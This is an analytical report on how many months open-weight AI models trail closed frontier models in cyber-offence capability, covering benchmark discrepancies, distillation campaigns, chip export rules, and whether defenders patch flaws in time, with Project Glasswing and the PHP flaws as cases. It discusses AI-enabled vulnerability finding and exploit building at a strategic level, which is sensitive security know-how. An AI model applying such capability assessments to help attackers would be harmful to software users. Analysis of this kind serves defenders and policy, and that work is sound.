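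| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Trend to September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months behind |
| IT之家, on Artificial Analysis | GLM-5.3 | General index, mostly private | 32 points; Opus 5.5 has 58 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days behind at release; 93 on December 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 175 days behind at release |

### Why the figures disagree

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and almost seven on the network attack. A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability because one failed step can end it. If one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 94% of the time, the first completes all 32 steps in 52% of attempts and the second in 14%. In real attacks a model can retry a step, but the results for Kimi K3 follow the same pattern.

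Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found that Kimi did well on short technical tasks. It was the first open-weight model to solve any of Irregular's long attack scenarios, but it solved none of the hardest challenges, which involve finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the remaining gap comes more from difficulty staying coherent over long operations and recovering from setbacks than from a lack of hacking knowledge.

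The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. No publicly tested model had solved any of Irregular's long scenarios by the end of 2025. Closed models began to do so in early 2026 and Kimi K3 followed that summer, so the lag to the first success was roughly half a year or less. Kimi K3 was still less reliable than the closed models, so the lag to equal reliability is longer. A defender facing an attacker who can make many attempts should plan around the lag to the first success.

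Old tests make models look more alike than they are. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which measures work on a computer's command line, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Opus 4.7, according to Tom's Hardware. On the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, it scored only 4.6% while Opus 5 scored 42.7%, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.7, which accounts for some of the difference, but an easy test would hide a gap in any case. Under CAISI's formula, if the better model has odds of success of 1,000 to 1 on a task, a model 400 points lower has odds of 100 to 1, so the two score 99.9% and 99%.

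Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and conclude that every benchmark belongs to one of them. In each era a leading company makes an advance and pulls ahead, and then others work out how it was done and close the gap. They found that the time open-weight models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. But catching up with that first model is easier than catching up with the current leader, which has kept improving.

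Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI checked this with a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. It scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for Mythos Preview. On a public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, treats the model's benchmark results as an upper limit on its ability.

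Weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's full ability, makes the floor look too low. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. The model scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint test published two weeks later, so differences of a few points may come from the test set-up.

Most of these comparisons also understate the lag because they count from a closed model's public release. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so counting from the announcement adds almost four months to the lag of any open-weight model that later matched it. thezvi put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, but only when counting from public release and ignoring models like Mythos.

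A reasonable estimate is that, in the summer of 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best released closed models in hacking skill by four to seven months. Separate tests by two government institutes support the lower end of that range. The lag is probably longer for complicated attacks on well-defended targets. It is also longer when measured from the leading companies' unreleased models, but nobody outside those companies can say by how much.

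### Trend lines

Extending the trend is an unreliable way to predict when the lag will disappear, since such extrapolations have a poor record. On Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. A straight line through those two points would have put the lag at about 310 days by late July 2026, but Kimi K3, whose weights were due out then, was 95 days behind.

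Between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag at release fell instead, by 31 days in about 100 days. At that rate it would reach zero at the end of May 2027. But Ergo, released four weeks after K3.1 Pro, was 175 days behind the frontier. Ergo did not set the floor, but it shows how much the result depends on which company publishes next.

Even the starting points for forecasts are uncertain. Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B's lag at 71 days, but Epoch AI rated the model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, so the lag was zero on Epoch's index. A forecaster using Epoch's figure would have started from no gap, but the gap later reopened.

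Mozilla's figures also suggest that open-weight models would overtake closed ones. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. With a lag of 4.4 months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Open-weight models gain on them by about 5% a month, so at these rates they would catch up after about eleven months, in the summer of 2027. It is hard to believe that they would then pull ahead if part of their progress comes from copying closed models.

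AISI's estimates of the gap fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, released that August, was 6–7 months behind. Barry used different tests, so this doesn't prove that the gap widened again, but it doesn't support a forecast that the gap would keep shrinking.

### The same months, a different gap

As in the earlier invented example, the same lag in months means a wider gap in capability when the frontier is moving faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Over the whole period since 2019 it had doubled about every 196 days. If the lag and the doubling time are both in days, the frontier can handle tasks longer than the floor can by a factor of

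2<sup>lag / doubling time</sup>.

In four months (about 122 days), the length of task that models can handle grows by a factor of about 2.6 at the faster pace and about 1.5 at the slower pace. If an open-weight model can handle a task that takes a person four hours, the closed frontier can handle one that takes more than ten hours at the faster pace, or about six hours at the slower pace.

The lag may therefore shrink while the gap in skill stays the same. A lag of almost nine months with a doubling time of 196 days gives a factor of 2.6, and so does a lag of four months with a doubling time of 89 days. If the first situation changed to the second, defenders would lose more than half their time to prepare, but their best model would be just as far ahead of the attacker's as before. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If progress in hacking became about 45% faster over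 the same period, open-weight models did not catch up in skill.

Epoch's two studies fit this reading, with an average gap of 7 points in the earlier one and 8 in the later one. But the 90% interval around the earlier figure runs from 0 to 14 points, which is too wide to be sure.

### What an ordinary computer can run

All the lags so far assume that the user can run the best open-weight model, which few people can do on their own machines. The main obstacle is memory. A model can run at full speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Their size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and needs about 744 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion and needs about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits, though the download is slightly larger. A good gaming graphics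 card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory.

Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The best open-weight model of any size was only 3 points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. The single-chip figure may understate the gap for a home user, because the chip can be one made for data centres. One example from Tom's Hardware needs at least 180 gigabytes.

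Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months home computers lagged behind the frontier in 2026, but Epoch AI's scores allow a rough one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, scored 144.9. Epoch lists it as the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, that model would take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on a gaming card. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 by April 2025. If the version people can run at home is as good as the hosted one, home computers were at least ten months behind the frontier, compared with four to six months for the best open-weight models.

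This is only one model, and its score is uncertain by several points in either direction. Storing the weights in fewer bits can also make a model slightly worse, which would lengthen the lag. Still, the estimate suggests that someone limited to a gaming computer is several months further behind the frontier than someone who can rent a server.

### Biology

No comparable estimate of the lag exists for help with biological weapons. AISI tested only computer security and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI was testing safeguards, so it did not check whether the answers were correct.

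The nearest evidence comes from general science tests. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Opus 4.8 and slightly below Mythos Preview's 93%. These scores are all so high that the test may not distinguish between the models even if they really differ, as happened with the mathematics test. On short-answer questions at the level of an international science olympiad, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and the closed models scored between 79% and 83%. Neither test shows whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work, where much of the difficulty is in handling materials and noticing what has gone wrong.

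These tests also leave out specialised biology tools such as AlphaFold. To measure the lag that matters for an engineered pathogen, researchers would have to give some beginners an open-weight model and others one of several older closed models, set them all the same harmless laboratory task, and find which closed model helped as much as the open-weight one.

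## What raises the floor and what slows it

The developers of the best open-weight models trail the leading companies by only a few months, despite having far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. More computing power generally produces better models, so something else must be making up the difference. If it is help from the frontier, the leading companies partly control how fast the floor rises.

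### Better methods and lower costs

The efficiency gains that Pilz and colleagues described for image recognition also occur in language models. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a language model to a set level of performance halved every 8–9 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power would need four halvings, or almost three years, to match the leader's current model.

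That assumes the developer's computing power stays constant. Hampton also reports that the computation used for top models doubles about every six months. If followers expand at the same rate and use equally good methods, their effective computing power, which counts better methods as extra computation, doubles about every 3.5 months. Let *d* be that doubling time, R the leader's advantage in computing power, and *s* the factor by which a follower cuts its costs by copying the leader. The expected lag is then

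L = d × log<sub>2</sub>(R/s).

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. With R = 16 and no copying, the formula gives a lag of 14 months. IFP estimates about 13, based on how capability has grown with computing power. But Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The difference would be explained if copying cut the computing power needed by a factor of four, because that removes two of the four doublings and halves the lag.

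The formula is crude because it assumes a company uses all its computing power for training and takes its rate of improvement from data that end in 2023. Chinese models are also an imperfect stand-in for the floor, since some are closed.

Hampton reports that the founder of the Chinese company 01.AI put the cost of training its Yi-Lightning model at $3 million, compared with an estimated $80–100 million for GPT-4. Yi-Lightning came out less than two years after GPT-4, and the halving trend alone would predict at most about a sevenfold saving over that time. Cheaper chips and carefully chosen data may explain some of the remaining difference, but the $3 million figure is the founder's own, and the claim that the models were comparable rests largely on one ranking.

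Capable models get cheaper to run as developers fit more skill into smaller ones. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten break-in scenarios built around real flaws that were not public. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, which can run on a laptop in compressed form, beat Opus 4.6 on some of them. The previous generation of small Qwen models could not complete the test at all. Lebovic cautions that the small model is not a general replacement for Opus.

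### Learning from a stronger model

A follower can copy the leader's ideas or its model's answers. Ideas spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders also benefit from what followers discover. Epoch AI thinks copying a model's answers does more to narrow the gap.

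In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the responses. This saves the developer much of the expensive work, because its model learns from finished solutions to hard problems instead of by trial and error, which takes many attempts, most of them useless. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on methods related to trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so followers can save more by using distillation.

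Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train several smaller ones. The smallest scored 84% on a set of mathematics problems, where R1 scored 97%, but only 34% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72%. Looking across many abilities, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computation needed by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten.

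In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accepts that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, which companies often use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected that the three companies had broken its terms of service and regional access restrictions. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and concentrated on coding by AI agents. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns and named Alibaba and Z.ai among the companies responsible.

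None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That denial covers only K3 and does not settle what Moonshot did with Claude before February. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials, in talks with their American counterparts that month, defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. The same article describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distillation from American models had spread from research into industry. Anthropic's count of exchanges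 depends on its own investigation, but there is little doubt that distillation from American models is common.

People disagree much more about how far distillation explains the short lag. IFP estimates that it cuts about 6.5 months from the 13-month delay that the shortage of computing power would otherwise cause Chinese companies. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks the gap could almost double without it. These estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's "several times", but IFP and Epoch AI both rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so their estimates are not independent.

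America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag is evidence of a regular cycle of copying and release. The evidence is weak because, in the formula, the lag stays constant whenever the follower's computing power remains the same fraction of the leader's, whether or not the follower copies anything.

On the other side, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says distillation is a good way to start a model off on reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert called the impact of the distillation campaigns Anthropic described in February "very mixed". Lebovic's tests also suggest that followers do more than imitate. GLM-5.1, which critics allege Z.ai distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 on the private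 break-in scenarios.

### Training an existing model further

GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of what a developer can add. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made it solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing the architecture. Z.ai trained the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, where it attempted tasks and earned rewards for succeeding. In one task, it had to find out why a training program was running slowly, speed it up, and prove that the results were no worse. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built some of them. Another agent graded the attempts, and Z.ai accepted that agent's verdicts only if it also passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

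In Z.ai's own tests, the model's score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but had not intended it to improve so much at exploiting them. Independent testing by Artificial Analysis found a smaller gain in general performance, 7 points on its main index. Z.ai also claimed that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in source code, and that this was the best score of any model. noze's *GLM-5.3* points out that this score was not on the test's public leaderboard on August 18, and that the same model's results can vary fivefold depending on how much information it gets about each flaw.

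The floor can rise without a new base model. GLM-5.2's weights were already on people's computers when Z.ai began improving it, and anyone with the weights, enough chips and enough skill could have trained it further without telling anybody. A safety test before release measures what the model can do at the time, and someone may later train it to do more. Few criminals could match Z.ai's whole effort, but they may want to improve the model at only one skill.

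Further training also helps a developer that lacks the computing power to train a new base model. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while its much larger GLM-5.5 was behind schedule. Several companies can also build on the same base model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a claim by a person at a Chinese developer that Kimi 2.5 and GLM-5 were both built on DeepSeek's open models, though nobody has verified this.

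### Better software around the model

In Semgrep's tests, the software that steered a model mattered more than the choice of model. *Beyond Fable*, by the security consultancy SRLabs, describes a similar result. SRLabs ran a small Qwen model on a Mac laptop to look for flaws in two applications. With suitable software to steer it, the model produced about as many findings as Opus 4.6 and GLM-5, without human prompting along the way. The number of findings does not show how many were correct or serious, and SRLabs still concluded that local models work best alongside frontier ones.

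This effect is hard to express in months, because the same software usually improves closed models too. But the software is easy to copy, and one good program can make many existing models more useful at once.

### Fewer chips

Published weights stay in circulation, so restrictions can slow the floor's rise but can hardly lower it. Since 2022, the United States has required licences to ship advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been renting the same chips in other countries. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

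A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires overseas data centres to get a licence before renting Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing this much have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

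If China lost all its rented computing power, the American advantage would grow from 16-fold to about 21-fold, and the lag predicted by the formula would grow by a month and a half. Losing the smuggled chips as well would bring the increase to three months. If the rule also slowed the growth of Chinese computing power, the lag would keep increasing.

Companies differ widely around this average. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro set the floor in early December, rents most heavily overseas. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before, doubling the interval would add three months to the average lag,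 unless another company published a comparable model in between.

The effect may fade as Chinese chips improve. Z.ai and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei to train on its processors, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap to widen in the near term while China's industry becomes less vulnerable to later restrictions. That will take some time. Manufacturing problems mean that CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory for AI chips, can use only about a fifth of the advanced memory it produces.

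### Making models harder to copy or download

The leading companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that Claude refuses. It says early evidence suggests these measures cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find workarounds.

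Even a cut that large may leave enough tokens to distil a model. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, while distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes about 4 billion. A 90% cut would leave MiniMax 10 billion tokens and a 99% cut would leave it 1 billion, so the defence might fail at the low end of Anthropic's range and succeed at the high end.

Coding is especially hard to protect from distillation. When an AI agent edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can record every action even if the reasoning is hidden, then run the tests to see which solutions worked. Hacking is largely coding, so the skill that most worries defenders is also one of the easiest to copy. Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's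 became harder to use.

A developer can slow the floor's rise more directly by keeping its weights private, as Alibaba did with its latest flagship Qwen model. But developers often change their minds. Meta campaigned for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. Withholding a model also makes a difference only if nobody else publishes one as good. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Inkling 2 Mini, a new American open-weight model, scores the same as Alibaba's downloadable Qwen 3.8-27B.

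### Will the lag grow to nine months?

The same Tom's Hardware article forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, compared with three to six months previously, if defences against distillation hold Chinese companies back further. It gives no source or method for the nine-month figure. The Reuters report it draws on contains no such estimate, only delays to particular models. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Z.ai, which had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, might not do so until the first quarter of 2027 or later, and that Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027. Tencent's president has said publicly that training of its models will slow.

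The capability gap had already widened by then. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a lead of 18 points, up from 12 in October. Most of the change came from a better closed model. The chip rule cannot have caused it, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks before the rule took effect.

A nine-month lag is still a plausible forecast. Starting from the seven-month average, the formula gives eight and a half months if China loses its rented computing power and nothing else changes. If Chinese companies also lost the whole fourfold saving from copying, the lag would be over 15 months.

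### Does the floor rise by itself?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese AI capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes distillation, espionage, purchased training environments and smuggled chips. Smuggled chips would work just as well if the frontier stopped advancing, so dependence on American supplies is not the same as dependence on the frontier.

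If the floor rises independently of the frontier, better defences against distillation should barely affect the lag, and the frontier should get further ahead if it speeds up. If the floor rises mainly because the frontier does, better defences should lengthen the lag. The floor should also speed up when the frontier does, and a pause at the frontier would slow it.

The record since 2024 better fits the view that widely available AI depends on the frontier. By METR's measure, the frontier has advanced about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019, yet the lag of widely available models, in months, has not clearly grown. However, growing computing budgets and the discovery of reasoning methods could have sped up both. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but the American advantage in chips could explain that without any copying.

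ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offers something closer to a test of whether distillation helps developers keep up. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil other developers' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. A shortage of computing power is a less likely explanation, because ByteDance is believed to have a large stock of Nvidia chips. However, this is only one company, and the account comes from a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* adds that Zhang thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake the leaders.

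Some evidence suggests that followers can improve without a stronger model to copy. GLM-5.1 outperformed its alleged teacher on Lebovic's test, and Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 improved through trial and error in its own workspaces. Better methods were also making AI cheaper to train long before anyone could distil from Claude. Even IFP's estimate implies that Chinese companies would keep advancing without distillation, about 13 months behind.

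So the floor would probably rise by itself, but help from the frontier may cut the lag roughly in half. According to ChinaTalk, this help goes somewhat beyond distillation, because followers can also buy training environments a few months after the leaders do, at a much lower price. All these estimates rest on thin evidence, and it may not get much better in 2027, because the chip rule and the new defences against distillation are taking effect together. If the average lag grows, it will be hard to tell which caused it. Comparing companies may reveal more, since ByteDance has chips but has given up distillation, while Moonshot reportedly still distils but may lose many of its chips. If ByteDance falls further behind than Moonshot, the case that followers depend on the frontier will be much stronger.

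## Whether defenders can use the lead in time

A lag of four to seven months protects people only if defenders use it. In computer security, someone has to find a flaw, write a fix, test that it works without breaking anything else, and install it on every machine that runs the software. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but the later steps still depend mostly on people, many of whom are volunteers or have other work to do.

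### From a flaw to a protected machine

Suppose a new frontier model can find flaws that earlier models missed, and an open-weight model can find the same flaws five months later. The numbers here are invented. Defenders with the frontier model take one month to find the flaws, one month to write and test patches, and six months to install them everywhere. They finish after eight months, but attackers can start after five, so the last machines to be patched are exposed for three months.

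A more capable guardian would shorten only the first two steps. Even if it found every flaw and wrote every repair in a day, installation would still take six months, leaving about a month of exposure. If defenders kept the same guardian but halved the installation time, they would finish in month 5, with no exposure.

AI might also speed up installation, for instance by checking whether an update will break a hospital's other software. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that AI can speed up monitoring and some kinds of repair, but that the strongest results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. It expects "severe vulnerability" in the period before such defences are fully in place. It cites experts who warn that AI-written code introduces new flaws in over 10% of cases, so faster repairs could create more work later.

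### What Project Glasswing found, and what got fixed

Project Glasswing is the main real-world test of whether defenders can use a lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group that, according to Help Net Security, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

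Some partners also fixed flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. The security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many fixes as usual in one release. Both companies own their code and employ people to fix it.

Open-source software usually depends on volunteer maintainers, and there the results were much worse. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported flaws to the people who look after them. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard with later ones:

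| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of repairs. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, and most of that time had not yet passed. Anthropic had probably missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. And the maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

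The first reason no longer holds. Even if all 629 repairs fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have been unrepaired more than five months later. Anthropic had also said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only the small minority of flaws that had been patched by then.

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers repaired about 100. The number of reported but unrepaired flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At 100 repairs a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of those reports are duplicates or false alarms, so the real backlog is smaller. But the example's assumption of one month for a repair is far too short for a maintainer with a backlog like this,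 and a more capable guardian would make the backlog longer.

Flaws also wait in a queue before they reach the maintainers. By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings as real flaws, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the findings these firms had reviewed. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without an independent check, partly because some had asked for everything at once. In October, Anthropic also launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. This removes a bottleneck at Anthropic but moves the work to maintainers, who were already overloaded.

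Outsiders have been harsher about the results. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, counted only 217 repairs in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated that figure, but it is probably too low. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 repairs. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity says he has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, more than twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Still, 629 repairs is only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported.

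Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94% of the reviewed findings were real. That figure includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainer does not intend to fix, so it overstates how many findings were useful. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By early November, he had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports because they did not describe security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had nine left to assess. New flaws are unusually hard to find in curl because many people and AI tools had already searched it, but each false alarm still took up a maintainer's time.

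A patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic warns on its dashboard that "patched" does not mean widely installed. Poireault's magazine reported in October that flaws attackers exploit typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's.

### How much of this needed Mythos

Anthropic claimed that Mythos was much better at both finding flaws and turning them into working attacks. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each claim.

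The evidence for the second claim was strong. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to build attacks, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. People who thought the two models were about equal were looking at results from an early version of Mythos, or from tests too easy to show the difference.

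It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Epoch found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations were searching much harder than before. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims.

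Epoch thought Mythos's advantage for defenders was mainly in sorting suspected flaws. Because the model is good at building attacks, it can test whether a flaw is real and how much damage it could do, which leaves fewer false alarms for people to check. If that is the main advantage, many defenders could probably start without special access. Customers of a scanning tool that Anthropic sold to businesses repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could pay to use. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were, and it thinks the repairs went faster largely because the customers were fixing their own code.

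Staged access can still be worthwhile even if people can find flaws without the restricted model. According to Epoch's evidence, Mythos gave its users a bigger advantage in attacking than in finding flaws, so keeping it from the public delayed the more dangerous ability.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs its own staged-access programme, Daybreak. When it released GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, it restricted the model's strongest defensive capabilities to members of Daybreak's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, according to SC Media. In June it had also announced Patch the Planet, an initiative with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects.

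Patch the Planet led to the discovery of two dangerous flaws in PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on about 70% of websites. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED and the Guardian, researchers at the company Calif used OpenAI's frontier models and their own expertise to find the flaws and build working attacks in early August. People had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought they were too complicated to exploit.

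The repairs came out on October 21, about eleven weeks later. By then Wiz, a security company owned by Google, and OpenAI itself had independently found the flaws, which is worrying because an attacker might have found them too. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, someone also leaked details before the repairs were ready, and volunteers had to do much of the work. Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, four days before the announcement.

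The lead was still useful in this case. The security company Hacktron gave AI models a working attack on the PHP flaws and asked them to adapt it to a different target. Frontier models did this within hours, while the open-weight models Hacktron tested never managed it, according to its *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*. If those open-weight models are a fair sample, the repairs came out before someone with only an open-weight model could have made full use of the flaws. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, also added protection about nine hours before the public announcement, including for non-paying customers. Those websites got some protection without installing anything, so central defences like this can avoid the slowest step.

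In mid-October, OpenAI ran an unreleased model for ten days to look for flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model flagged 2,300 suspected flaws and built 948 working attacks that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost about $1.2 million, according to the early November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). During those ten days, other contributors repaired just over 100 similar flaws. At that pace, the kernel's developers would need about three months to repair 948, assuming each attack uses a different flaw and nobody finds others in the meantime. Owners of Linux machines would then have to install the repairs.

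### What attackers can learn from a repair

In the example, attackers had to wait until month 5 for an open-weight model that could find the flaws. But a published repair shows which part of the program has changed, and attackers can use that to work out the flaw without a model that could find it by itself. If a weaker model can make use of the repair, attackers can start in month 2, when defenders publish it. The exposure would then grow from three months to six and no longer depend on the length of the lag.

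The patch gap is the time between when developers publish a fix and when users install it. Part of this gap can pass before users are able to install anything, because open-source developers often add a fix to their public code days or weeks before they release the next version of the program.

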